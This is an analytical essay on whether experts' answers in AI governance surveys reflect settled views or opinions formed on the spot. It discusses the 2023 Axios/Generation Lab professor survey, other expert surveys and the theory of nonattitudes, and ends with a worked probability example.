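# Real and manufactured opinions in expert surveys on AI governance

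## Why an expert's answer may not be an existing opinion

Expert surveys on AI governance ask people who build or study artificial intelligence how society should control it, and often which institution should do it. Journalists and officials use the results as a guide to what people who understand the technology want. But survey researchers have known for more than sixty years that people readily answer questions they have never considered before. If computer scientists do this when they choose between a new agency and an international treaty, their choice deserves less weight than it usually gets. Few researchers have tested this directly, so most of the evidence comes from studies of the general public and other professions.

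A survey from the summer of 2023 makes a convenient case. The American news outlet Axios, the polling firm Generation Lab and Syracuse University asked computer science professors which body would be best at regulating AI. The questionnaire went out by email between 14 July and 6 August, and 213 professors at 65 of the top 100 US computer science programs answered it, according to Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023). The full set of results appeared in Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* (2023):

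| Answer | Share of professors |
|---|---|
| A new federal "Department of AI" | 37% |
| A global organisation or treaty | 22% |
| Congress | 16% |
| AI cannot be regulated | 14% |
| The White House | 4% |
| The private sector | 3% |
| AI should not be regulated | 3% |

Cyrus Beschloss, Generation Lab's chief executive, told Axios that the most interesting finding was how strongly experts preferred a new department to Congress, the president or a global charter. That reading assumes the professors had compared these options and decided which they preferred.

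The figures date from 2023. When they were published, Axios noted, the White House had drafted an outline of people's rights in relation to AI and persuaded companies to make voluntary safety promises, and the Senate was about to open a series of forums on AI. Semafor (2023) reported that OpenAI's founders had called for an international authority only that May, about seven weeks before the survey began. Some of the professors had no doubt followed the debate closely, but others may not have compared a government department with a treaty organisation until they answered the questionnaire.

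### Whether respondents could decline to choose

The professors answered a closed question, one with a fixed list of answers. Survey writers who suspect that some respondents have no view on such a question have two standard remedies. One is a no-opinion option, an extra answer such as "don't know" or "not familiar enough to say". The other is a filter question, asked first to find out whether the person has an opinion at all. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the early research, gives an example of a filter from a 1960 American election study. Interviewers read out a statement that government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, asked whether the person had any opinion on it, and put the question itself only to those who said yes.

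These remedies can change results a good deal. In 1978 the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, asked people to place themselves on a scale from conservative to liberal. Smith reports that 4.7% answered "don't know" when the interviewer did not mention that option, compared with 22.4% when the interviewer offered it.

The published accounts of the summer 2023 survey do not list such an option for the professors. The seven shares add up to 99%, and rounding explains the missing point, so either the list had no such option, hardly anyone chose it, or Generation Lab left out those who did before calculating the percentages. The two answers that reject regulation are no substitute, because "AI cannot be regulated" is itself a position. Generation Lab's *A.I. Experts Survey* page also gives 218 respondents instead of 213, without explaining the difference.

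The same partners ran a second survey that October, with 216 professors, and this time Generation Lab (2023) published the wording of every question next to the results. One question, on how good AI was at generating deepfakes (fabricated audio and video), had a no-opinion option, "Not knowledgeable on the topic", which 1% of the professors chose. The policy questions show no such option. One asked which one of eight dimensions of AI regulation the US government should focus on. Another asked whether the government should build a national stockpile of AI chips, perhaps using the Defense Production Act, and explained in brackets what that law allows the president to do, presumably because the pollster expected some professors not to know. But the four answers ranged from "definitely" yes to "definitely" no, with no option for professors who could not judge, and 72% chose one of the two hedged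 answers, "possibly" and "probably not".

So the respondents could say they did not know on the technical question, where they were least likely to need that option, but not on the legal one. The summer question about institutions probably followed the same pattern, though the October questionnaire does not prove it. Some respondents did admit to uncertainty when the October survey let them write freely. Generation Lab published, without counts, the words that professors used when asked which company was doing the most concerning work, and these included "unsure" and "idk" (I don't know).

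In a 2023 poll of the public by Axios and the firm Morning Consult on whether humans or AI were smarter, 28% said that they did not know or had no opinion, according to figures collected by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The poll does not show how many professors would have given such an answer to the question about institutions if they had been offered it, and experts may well need that option less than the public does.

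### A settled view, a judgment made on the spot, or a guess

An attitude here means a view on an issue that a person holds before being asked and still holds after the interview. A nonattitude is the lack of such a view in someone who answers anyway. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) that large parts of the American electorate had no meaningful beliefs even on issues that political elites had fought over for years. Some people with no view say "don't know". Others give an ordinary answer, which is a problem because it looks the same as an answer from someone who has a view.

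As Smith pointed out, Converse's concept is rather imprecise. It covers people who have no idea what the question refers to, and apparently also people who understand the issue but had no earlier feeling about it, and who take a position that honestly reflects what they think at that moment. This difference matters a lot in a survey of experts on a new subject.

Suppose three professors all tick "Department of AI" and appear in the published table as supporters of a department. Anna has served on government advisory panels and concluded years ago that AI needs its own regulator, so she is reporting a settled view. Ben has never thought about a department, but he has long doubted that companies will police themselves and believes that legislatures move too slowly for fast-changing technology. He reads the list, rules out the private sector and Congress, and decides that a department suits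 him best, forming a judgment on the spot from values he already had. Carl has no view on any of it and wants to finish the questionnaire, so he guesses, ticking something that sounds respectable.

Only Carl's answer gives no information about what he wants, and next month he might tick the treaty. His opinion is fully manufactured, because the question produced it, he did not hold it before, and he would not reliably give it again. Ben did not hold his opinion before either, but he will still have the same values next month, and they will probably lead him to much the same answer. If they lead him to a different one because a different consideration (any reason, value or memory that pushes an answer one way) happens to come to mind first, then his answer was manufactured too. Smith thought that attitudes and nonattitudes lie on a continuum, and real respondents will often fall somewhere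 between Ben and Carl.

Discarding Ben's answer would be a mistake. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter on measuring values, describes the idea that people already have reasonably well-defined opinions about most things as "an article of faith" among researchers, and treats it as open to doubt. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, offer the alternative view that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. On that account, Ben is doing what everyone does with an unfamiliar choice. Counting only long-held opinions would exclude nearly everyone on a question as new as AI regulation was in 2023.

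People can also answer sensibly from their values, without guessing, even when they know few facts. In Smith's example, a free-market conservative can oppose a minimum wage increase without knowing the current rate because he opposes minimum wages in principle, and a liberal can support the increase because she favours redistribution.

To judge a proposal by a value they hold, respondents need a correct idea of how the two connect, and on-the-spot judgments can get this badly wrong. When the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about the Monetary Control Act, many who answered seem to have favoured it because they wanted to curb inflation and assumed that was the Act's purpose. They had a real attitude towards inflation but not towards the Act, which, Smith notes, actually dealt with bank regulations.

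The professors' answers may contain a similar mixture. Only 3% chose the private sector, which probably reflects a real opinion, since a professor can distrust self-regulation without knowing how any agency works. The gap between the 37% who chose a department and the 22% who chose a global body is harder to interpret, because a respondent with good reasons for preferring one must believe something about what each could do.

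Research in another field suggests that scientists' general outlook shapes their views on regulation. *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* recounts a survey of nanotechnology experts by Elizabeth Corley and colleagues, in which those who saw more risk in the technology were more supportive of regulating it. Scientists who worked out their regulatory preferences from a broad sense of danger would be expected to produce this correlation, but scientists who had thought about regulation for years could produce it too. The finding therefore cannot separate the Annas from the Bens, though it is evidence that the scientists were not all Carls.

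### Knowing AI and knowing institutions

The professors surveyed were experts in computing, but the question was about government. The survey's sponsors presented them as experts on the subject. In Syracuse University's release, the university's Margaret Talev credited them with "significant subject-matter expertise", and her colleague Hamid Ekbia called the results valuable because respondents were close to the development of AI techniques. Both descriptions are fair accounts of the professors' knowledge of computing.

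A technical expert, someone trained in building or studying AI systems, can know exactly how engineers train a language model and know very little about regulators, treaties or agencies. Choosing well among the institutional options on the list requires knowing how each one works. Only Congress can create a federal department, so "Congress" and "Department of AI" are not separate alternatives. Anyone who wants the department needs Congress to act first, and must then decide how much power Congress should give it. A treaty binds only the states that join it. Each kind of body also has its own difficulties with hiring specialists, inspecting private companies and resisting pressure from the industry it oversees. A computer science degree doesn't cover any of this. Professors may have learned it elsewhere, and some have worked in or with government, but we can't tell which ones from the job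 title.

In its description of the method, Axios acknowledged that the professors' views might differ from those of the population if they rested more on an understanding of technology than on expertise in politics. It also noted that specialists from other fields had not taken part. This is a good caveat, but Axios put it near the end of an article whose first sentence stated what "AI experts" favoured.

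Expertise in one field may not carry over well to another. In the 1980s, psychologists asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise crop production. Political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union had a clear advantage, while university chemists reasoned at about the level of novices. Schraagen found some carry-over in *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, which recorded people thinking aloud while they designed an experiment on an unfamiliar topic. Experts still broke the problem into parts and dealt with them in a set order, which partly made up for what they did not know. But those experts were working within their own field. Designing a regulator is further from computer science than one experiment is from another, so the chemists look like the closer comparison.

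Computer scientists' technical knowledge still makes them well placed to judge whether an outsider could check what a model can do, or whether a proposed rule refers to something engineers can measure. A question about the tasks a regulator must perform would draw on that knowledge much more directly than a question about which body should perform them.

### Two different problems: samples and honesty

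Critics of expert surveys often complain about who answered, which is a separate problem from whether the answers were existing opinions. Generation Lab (2023) called its 213 professors "a representative sample", but they were computer science professors in general, and some may do little work on AI. According to Generation Lab's *AI Expert Survey* page, the firm compiles lists of scholars for its expert studies from university sources, beginning with the most selective institutions, and pays those who complete a survey. Professors with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, and the report by Axios gives no response rate that would help to judge this. The Pew Research Center (2025) was more careful, stating that the results of its survey of AI experts represent only those who responded.

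Better sampling would make the respondents more representative, but it would not stop them from guessing. If every computer science professor in the country had replied, the table would show exactly how the profession answers this question, but an unknown share of the 37% would still be guesses. In principle, reducing one problem can even worsen the other. A survey that attracts mainly people with strong views has a less representative sample but quite possibly fewer guesses.

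A dishonest respondent, unlike Carl, has an attitude but reports a different one, perhaps because the true one would look bad to colleagues. For example, a professor may privately think that AI companies should regulate themselves but tick "Department of AI" because that seems the respectable answer. In practice, dishonesty is hard to tell apart from having no opinion, because embarrassment can influence both kinds of respondent. Smith uses the label "false conformist" both for the person who hides an unpopular view behind the approved answer and for the person with no view who works out the approved answer from the question. A promise of anonymity may persuade the first to answer frankly. It may also make it easier for the second to admit to having no opinion, if the questionnaire offers that option.

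## What expert surveys on AI governance have asked, and how familiar respondents were with the subject

The professors in the 2023 Axios survey had to pick one institution from a list. Other researchers have seldom asked experts to make that choice. They have asked how much machine learning researchers trust various organisations, which safety practices AI companies should adopt, or what foreign policy experts expect the world to look like in 2035. Most of these answers don't show which way of governing AI the respondents prefer, though journalists and officials can easily read them all as support for one way over another.

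Two of these surveys asked AI researchers about governance. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers, which they believe is the largest such sample so far. They published in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024, so these views are more than two years old. They also describe the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts, which included questions about governance and responsibility. They note that experts and the public both wanted more regulation.

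Other surveys reached people who work on policy. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and 51 replied. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed its members and partner institutes in 2026, and Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, another American think tank. Of the 111, 87% had worked in the US government or still did.

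A smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), focused more on AI risk than on governance. It asked 111 AI experts which safety concepts they knew and tested whether a short reading changed their opinions.

| Survey | Respondents | Form of the questions | No-opinion option | Randomised wording | Same people asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
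| Zhang and colleagues | 524 machine learning researchers | Ratings of trust, importance and support | On almost all questions; 3–6% chose it where they give the figure | None reported, but each person rated a random five organisations | No comparison of individuals |
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 AI safety and governance specialists | Agree or disagree with 50 statements | Yes; up to 25.5% chose it | None reported | No |
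| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers | Lists, agree or disagree, one open question | On training data; 5% chose it | None reported | No |
| Brandt and Segal | 362 responses from foreign policy experts | Sliders and fixed answers | None mentioned | None reported | No |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 national security practitioners | Rankings, ratings, fixed answers, open questions | On many questions; 17% chose it on arms control | None; everyone saw the answers in the same order | No |
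| Field | 111 AI experts | Agree or disagree with nine statements | None mentioned | Random readings, same wording | Only before and after the reading |

None of these researchers report a split-sample experiment on a governance question, in which random halves of the sample get different versions, and none surveyed the same people again weeks or months later. Zhang and colleagues recommend such follow-ups in future work. Some of their respondents had already answered a survey in 2016, and the share of researchers who wanted AI safety to have more priority rose from 47% in that survey to 68% in 2019. But the definition of AI safety changed between the surveys, and the comparison is between two whole samples, not between each person's two answers. Readers therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as how often respondents said they didn't know, to judge whether the answers were existing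 attitudes.

### Trust, preferences and predictions

Zhang and colleagues came closest to asking who should govern AI. They asked researchers how much they would trust each of several organisations to act in the public's interest if it could strongly shape advanced AI, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust). Non-governmental scientific associations scored 2.12 on average, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Google scored 1.35, the US government 0.94 and Facebook 0.58.

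The trust ratings don't show which institution researchers would prefer to regulate AI. A researcher can trust the European Union more than the US government and still want the US government to regulate AI, because most of the leading companies are American. The ratings also don't show whether researchers want any of these organisations to have so much influence, since respondents had to suppose that each one did.

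Some of the ratings look like existing attitudes. Researchers with a first degree from China gave the Chinese government an average rating of 1.30, while those with one from the United States gave it 0.14. The groups had only 14 and 27 people, but respondents who were guessing would not differ this much by where they had studied. Most of them had presumably formed a view of the Chinese government long before the survey.

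The second-highest average score, 2.08, went to an intergovernmental AI research organisation "similar to CERN", the European physics laboratory. This score is harder to interpret because the questionnaire named no actual organisation, so researchers had no record to judge. They probably worked out their answers from their good opinion of CERN, much as Ben in the earlier example worked out his choice from his general values. Their trust might change if they knew which governments would pay for the organisation and who would run it.

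Schuett and colleagues asked respondents for their preferences, using 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do, such as letting outsiders audit their models. They defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of tasks. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement, and 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. The researchers suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, because respondents could support an audit without saying who would conduct it or what would happen if a model failed.

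The 51 respondents gave 2,285 ratings, or about 45 each, and took a median of 11 minutes to complete the survey. That leaves roughly 15 seconds per statement. Someone who has worked on model audits for years can report a view in that time, but it would be difficult to form a new one about an unfamiliar practice.

The Council on Foreign Relations mostly asked for predictions. Respondents moved a slider to show how coherent or fragmented they expected the governance of AI to be in 2035, and more than 80% put it on the fragmented side. This does not show what they wanted, since an expert who expects competing national rules may regret them or think them safer than a single bad treaty. Yet Brandt and Segal's shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, puts this result under the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing", which presents a forecast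 about 2035 as a judgment of the present. A separate question gives that judgment some support, because only 5% thought that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI.

The summary changes the meaning of another result in the same way. In it, Brandt and Segal write that more than 70% of respondents called a serious AI accident "the most likely trigger for change". According to the full results, respondents judged how various events would affect governance if they happened, which is different from judging which event is most likely to lead to change. More than 70% thought that an accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% thought the same of a binding international treaty.

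Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for both predictions and preferences in one questionnaire, and their results show how far the two can differ. When practitioners were asked what would reduce catastrophic risks from AI, they had the least confidence in international coordination, which 44% rated as effective. But 61% thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. These answers don't contradict each other, because the two questions cover different dangers, but it would have been wrong to infer from the practitioners' doubts about coordination that they opposed such agreements.

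Of the questions in these surveys, the one on arms control also comes closest to covering an institutional option that experts know from their own work, since the sample included former arms control officials. Fourteen respondents chose "Other", and most of them gave conditional support. Some doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement, and others wanted non-binding norms to come first. People who had never considered the issue would be less likely to raise conditions like these.

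In 2035 researchers will be able to check the predictions about fragmentation, but no later event can show whether a professor really preferred a federal department to a treaty. For preferences, they have to look at whether the professor gives the same answer again or gives reasons that fit it.

### How often experts said they did not know

Machine learning researchers rarely used the no-opinion option when they had one. Zhang and colleagues found that 3% answered "I don't know" when asked how much priority AI safety should have, and 4% or 5% when asked about military uses of AI. The highest figure they report, 6%, was for a question on whether research institutions should review the ethics of a paper before publication. That question had no neutral answer, which may have led some undecided people to choose "I don't know".

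Unfortunately, they do not give the figure for the trust ratings, where it would help most. When calculating averages, they also replaced every "don't know" and missing answer with the average answer. This is a common way to handle gaps in data and should barely change the averages, but readers cannot tell from the trust scores how many people had no view of, say, the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups.

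O'Donovan and colleagues directly compared researchers with the public. They asked researchers whether AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text and images. Only 5% answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in a 2023 poll. Researchers work with training data, so we would expect more of them to have an answer. The gap may also partly reflect who replied, since the response rate was only 7.6%.

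Academic researchers seem stricter than the public, since 47% of them wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators, against 37% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the public's "don't know" answers explain part of this difference. Those answers may explain nearly all of it. Of the 75% of the public who gave an opinion, 49% wanted explicit permission. If academics chose "don't know" at the same 5% rate as the whole sample, the share among academics who gave an opinion is also 49%.

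The specialists surveyed by Schuett and colleagues knew much more about governance than the average machine learning researcher, but on some statements far more of them said they did not know. The share was 25.5% for a statement that companies should use enterprise risk management (managing all of an organisation's risks within one framework), 22.2% for notifying affected parties before releasing a powerful model, and 17.9% for letting AI companies scrutinise one another. The researchers concluded that many respondents "simply did not know what enterprise risk management is", even though the statement gave two examples of such frameworks, and said they should have described it more accessibly.

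Without a no-opinion option, those 13 people would have had to skip the statement or choose a point on the scale. Some would probably have agreed, as most respondents did with nearly every other statement. The average agreement with enterprise risk management would then have partly reflected the answers of people who did not know what it was.

National security practitioners also often said they were uncertain. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 17% were uncertain about arms control agreements, and 27% about whether AI would make escalation between the United States and China more likely. When asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI, 24% felt too uncertain to say.

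The "don't know" rate did not simply fall as respondents' knowledge of governance rose. The questions differed too much for a fair comparison, and "unsure" may be easier to tick than "I don't know". Still, the pattern fits an idea O’Donovan and colleagues take from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. If the same is true of institutions, machine learning researchers' low "don't know" rates could partly reflect their distance from governance. That is speculation, but it is a reason not to treat a low rate as proof that respondents were well informed.

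Leaving out uncertain respondents can also make a view seem more common than it was. In the foreword to the national security report, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report in the results that only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both of the questions needed for this comparison. The majority was 61% of those 56, or about 34 people, which is 31% of the whole sample.

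### Undefined terms and the one greatest worry

Respondents with firm opinions may still interpret the same question differently. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. They didn't define AGI, and they warn that the answers therefore depend on what each respondent understood by it. They also left "open source" undefined when they asked whether advanced AI models should be open source, which most researchers favoured. For some people the term means that anyone can download the finished model, while for others the company must also publish the code and training data, so the majority could include people who would disagree about any actual rule.

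Defining a term may steer people or make them reject the question, but leaving it undefined makes the result much harder to use. The answer "neither" is also hard to interpret, because it could come from someone who sees good arguments on both sides, finds the term meaningless, or has never thought about it.

The most quoted finding from this survey came from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A research team read 3,718 answers and assigned each to up to three categories. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, got 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention such risks receive in media and policy.

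The 3.4% figure is consistent with the 77% of Field's respondents who agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The same person could easily agree with that statement and still name something other than extinction as their greatest worry. The open question allowed only one answer, so the 3.4% excludes anyone who ranked extinction second. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers instead state how probable they think such an outcome is. Someone who puts it at 10% may still write "misinformation" in response to the open question, because misinformation is already happening.

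A list also reminds people of things they would not have thought of themselves. When the same researchers answered a closed question on how AI could harm people's lives, the use of data without consent was among their top three choices. When they had to supply an answer themselves, only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% training data. The drop is partly due to having to name a single worry, and presumably also to the missing list.

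The 3.4% also depends on how the team divided its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, and its example of the last was an answer predicting "Eventual disempowerment of humans". The AI Impacts question instead covered extinction and permanent disempowerment together. Adding the four categories gives at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The true combined share is probably lower, since one answer could count in several categories, and not everyone who worries about alignment is thinking of extinction. Still, a reasonable change in the coding could have moved existential risk from the middle of the table to near the top.

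The open question is still no worse than a closed one, and it is less likely to have manufactured answers, because respondents had to supply the content themselves. It measures what is foremost in researchers' minds, and it is good evidence that extinction was not the main worry of most of them in 2024. Governance does not seem to have been their main worry either, since only 4.0% named regulation, a category that covered both too little and too much of it. A person can, however, have a settled view on regulation without it being their greatest worry.

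### How well respondents knew the subject

Zhang and colleagues gave researchers a short definition of AI safety research and asked how familiar they were with it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Only 3% chose 0, and 15% chose 4. But familiarity with a technical field is the wrong measure for the question about trust in organisations. Zhang and colleagues did not ask the researchers how much they knew about what the United Nations or the European Union can do.

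In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 73% of respondents rated their familiarity with international relations or global governance at four or five on a five-point scale, but only 39% did so for technical developments in AI. Unlike the computer science professors, they were more familiar with institutions than with technology. Yet one of their main tasks was to predict how many countries and companies would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, which depends heavily on technical questions such as how much such models will cost.

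Brandt and Segal found that responses clustered towards the two ends of the slider, with only 10% near the middle. If many respondents had no view, we might expect more answers near the midpoint. Brandt and Segal suggest that the split reflects disagreement over whether larger models will keep getting better, or different ideas of what it means for AI to spread. If respondents understood the ends of the slider differently, some of the apparent disagreement was about what the words meant.

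These were all self-ratings of a broad field. Field asked about specific concepts, which gives a much clearer picture. Most of the people he invited had published at a major machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of those who did were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their knowledge of four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well":

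| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values and interests) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than humans) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (different goals leading to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI pursuing what a wiser humanity would want) | 77% |
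| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (a principle of machine learning theory) | 43% |

In the abstract, Field writes that only 21% of the experts in this survey had heard of instrumental convergence. The results show that this widely repeated figure is actually the share who knew the concept fairly well or well. About 16% more must have known it a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. Some of the remaining 63% had also heard of it but knew nothing more about it.

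An expert can also have a view on an idea without knowing the term for it. Among the same experts, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Some may have met the idea under another name, and others probably formed an opinion when they read the statement.

Familiarity was modestly related to opinion. Only 15% of respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. The better respondents knew instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, meaning the two answers shared about 5% of their variation.

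Field infers that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between unfamiliarity and scepticism fits that explanation, but it would also arise if people who already worry about AI read more about it. The few safety researchers in the sample may also account for much of the correlation. They knew the concepts well, and their average agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics.

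The reading experiment could in principle separate these explanations, because it gave people new information at random. Respondents rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four short texts, and rated the statements again. Three texts warned about dangerous technology: an excerpt by computer scientist Stuart Russell, an essay by engineer Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *Wired* magazine article that avoided AGI and extinction, was the baseline. Of the 111 respondents, 87 got past the reading. On average they became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small for Field to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

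Field favours the interpretation that the experts had settled worldviews. Those who thought of future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch a system off, a pattern that random guesses would not produce. Some respondents had also apparently met the arguments before. One dismissed the text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

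But the treatment was weak, since reading the text took less than five minutes. Respondents then rated the same nine statements again in the same questionnaire, when many could remember their first answers and may have wanted to seem consistent. The groups were also small, with some 22 people each if they were about equal. A simple comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Measuring opinions beforehand makes the test more sensitive, but the study could still have missed a modest difference between the texts.

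An average can also stay the same while individuals change their answers, as when ten people become a point more worried and ten others a point less worried. People who guess would produce this kind of movement, so we cannot infer from the small average shift how many of the experts had real attitudes. The statements were also mostly about what AI will be like and how dangerous it is. None of the researchers discussed here gave computer scientists a page on how a regulator or a treaty organisation works and then asked them again which one they would choose.

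## What theories say lies behind an unstable answer

When researchers ask people the same policy question several times, they find far more switching than real changes of mind can explain. For example, a computer scientist asked how to govern AI might choose a new federal department in June and a global treaty in September without having changed her mind. Researchers have disagreed about the cause since the 1960s. Some think these respondents have no opinion, while others blame vague questions, mixed feelings or lack of effort. The cause matters because better wording would help if the questions are vague, but it can't reveal opinions that people don't have.

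Researchers developed these theories mainly by interviewing the American public about their policy preferences. None of these researchers tested AI experts choosing between institutions, so applying the theories to such experts involves some guesswork.

### Fixed views and coin flips

Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor, because less time had passed. Converse argued that the only plausible explanation was a mix of people who hold a fixed view and report it every time, and people who answer as if they were flipping a coin. His "black-and-white" model therefore includes people like Anna and Carl from the earlier example, but no one like Ben.

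Converse tested the model by separating people who had switched sides between 1956 and 1958 from those who had not. According to the model, all the switchers are coin-flippers, so their 1958 answers should not help predict their 1960 answers. The others are a mixture of people with fixed views and coin-flippers who happened to give the same answer twice. For the question on whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, he calculated that the correlation between the 1958 and 1960 answers should be 0 among the switchers and 0.47 among the others. (A correlation of 0 means that one answer does not help predict the next, and 1 means a perfect match.) The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

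Converse had picked this question because he expected it to fit the model. People with real views on the role of government rarely give them up, and he thought most others had never considered the matter. By his estimate, less than 20% of the electorate had a real view. The other questions fit somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small "third force" of people who had really changed their minds.

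Converse argued that badly written questions did not explain the unstable answers, and his evidence for this is probably the strongest part of his case. He searched the interviews for people who had shown concern about a subject, such as race, without being prompted, and then looked at their answers to the fixed question on it. Those answers were considerably more stable, though still less stable than people's loyalty to a political party. If bad wording had caused the instability, it should have affected these people's answers as well.

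Converse also estimated that about 18 out of 20 congressmen would take the same side again after two years, but he inferred this from their voting records rather than repeat interviews, and it may not apply to computer scientists. He thought that people form real opinions on the few controversies that interest them, so someone with firm views on race might have none on foreign aid. By the same reasoning, a professor could have a fixed view on whether companies should release their models openly and still answer questions about treaties at random.

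### Stable opinions and vague questions

Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, re-examined the same three interviews. They rejected the idea that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes and concluded that Converse had greatly underestimated the number. They objected to his inferring from a changed answer that a person had no attitude. A person's attitude can stay the same while her answer varies with her mood, the people around her, or how well the available answers fit what she thinks. Pierce and Rose therefore treated each answer as a sample of one person's attitude over time, much as a survey samples a population.

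Attitudes and answers are different things, but Smith thought that Pierce and Rose separated them too sharply. If we assume that everyone has a stable attitude, any amount of switching between answers looks like variation around it, and no pattern of answers could show that someone had no attitude.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, made a similar argument with a more exact model, in which an answer is the person's true opinion plus an error caused by vague questions and answer categories. For example, an expert who mildly favours a federal department may answer differently depending on whether she is thinking that day of a body that licenses AI models or one that only gives advice. Achen estimated that such errors accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency in Converse's data.

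He also checked whether some kinds of people made larger errors than others. If ignorance were the cause, uninformed people should have made much larger errors, but he found only slight differences across the population. This was good evidence against Converse at the time, but it looks weaker now. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that later researchers, who measured political awareness with knowledge tests, found that more aware people do give steadier answers. Zaller and Feldman also complain that nobody has explained what produces the errors, even though they usually make up half or more of the variation in answers. Without an explanation, they argue, "measurement error" is just another name for variation that we don't understand.

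Achen's theory implies that vague questions in expert surveys may cause the most trouble for the people who know the most. He noted that Converse's questions had to be rewritten for congressmen, who found the simple wording hard to answer. An expert who has worked with regulators knows that "a new agency" could mean many things, while a colleague who hasn't may answer without hesitation.

### Why three interviews cannot settle the dispute

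Converse's model is hard to tell from Achen's. Suppose, for example, that in each round of interviews half the experts choose a department and half choose a treaty organisation, and that the correlation between their answers in any two rounds is 0.4.

In Converse's model, 40% of the experts have fixed views and 60% answer at random, as if flipping a coin. Experts with fixed views always repeat their answers, and the random answers are unrelated from one round to the next, so the overall correlation between rounds is 0.4. An expert who answers at random gives the same answer three times with probability 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. The share of all experts who give the same answer three times is therefore 0.40 + 0.60 × 1/4 = 55%.

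On Achen's model, every expert has a fixed view, but the question measures it with a reliability of only 0.4. If *p* is the probability that an expert's answer matches her true view, then with two options and an even split, the correlation between two interviews is (2*p* − 1)². Setting this to 0.4 gives *p* ≈ 0.816, so each expert reports her true view about 82% of the time and the opposite view about 18%. The share who give the same answer three times is again 55%, since *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³ = 0.544 + 0.006 = 0.55.

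If answers split evenly and the correlation between them is 0.4, 55% of experts must give the same answer all three times, however they arrive at their answers. Three answers can be compared in three pairs. If all three answers are the same, all three pairs match, and otherwise exactly one pair does. With this split and correlation, a pair matches 70% of the time, so the average expert has 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 matching pairs. To produce that average, 55% of experts must have three matching pairs and 45% must have one, because 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 1 = 2.1.

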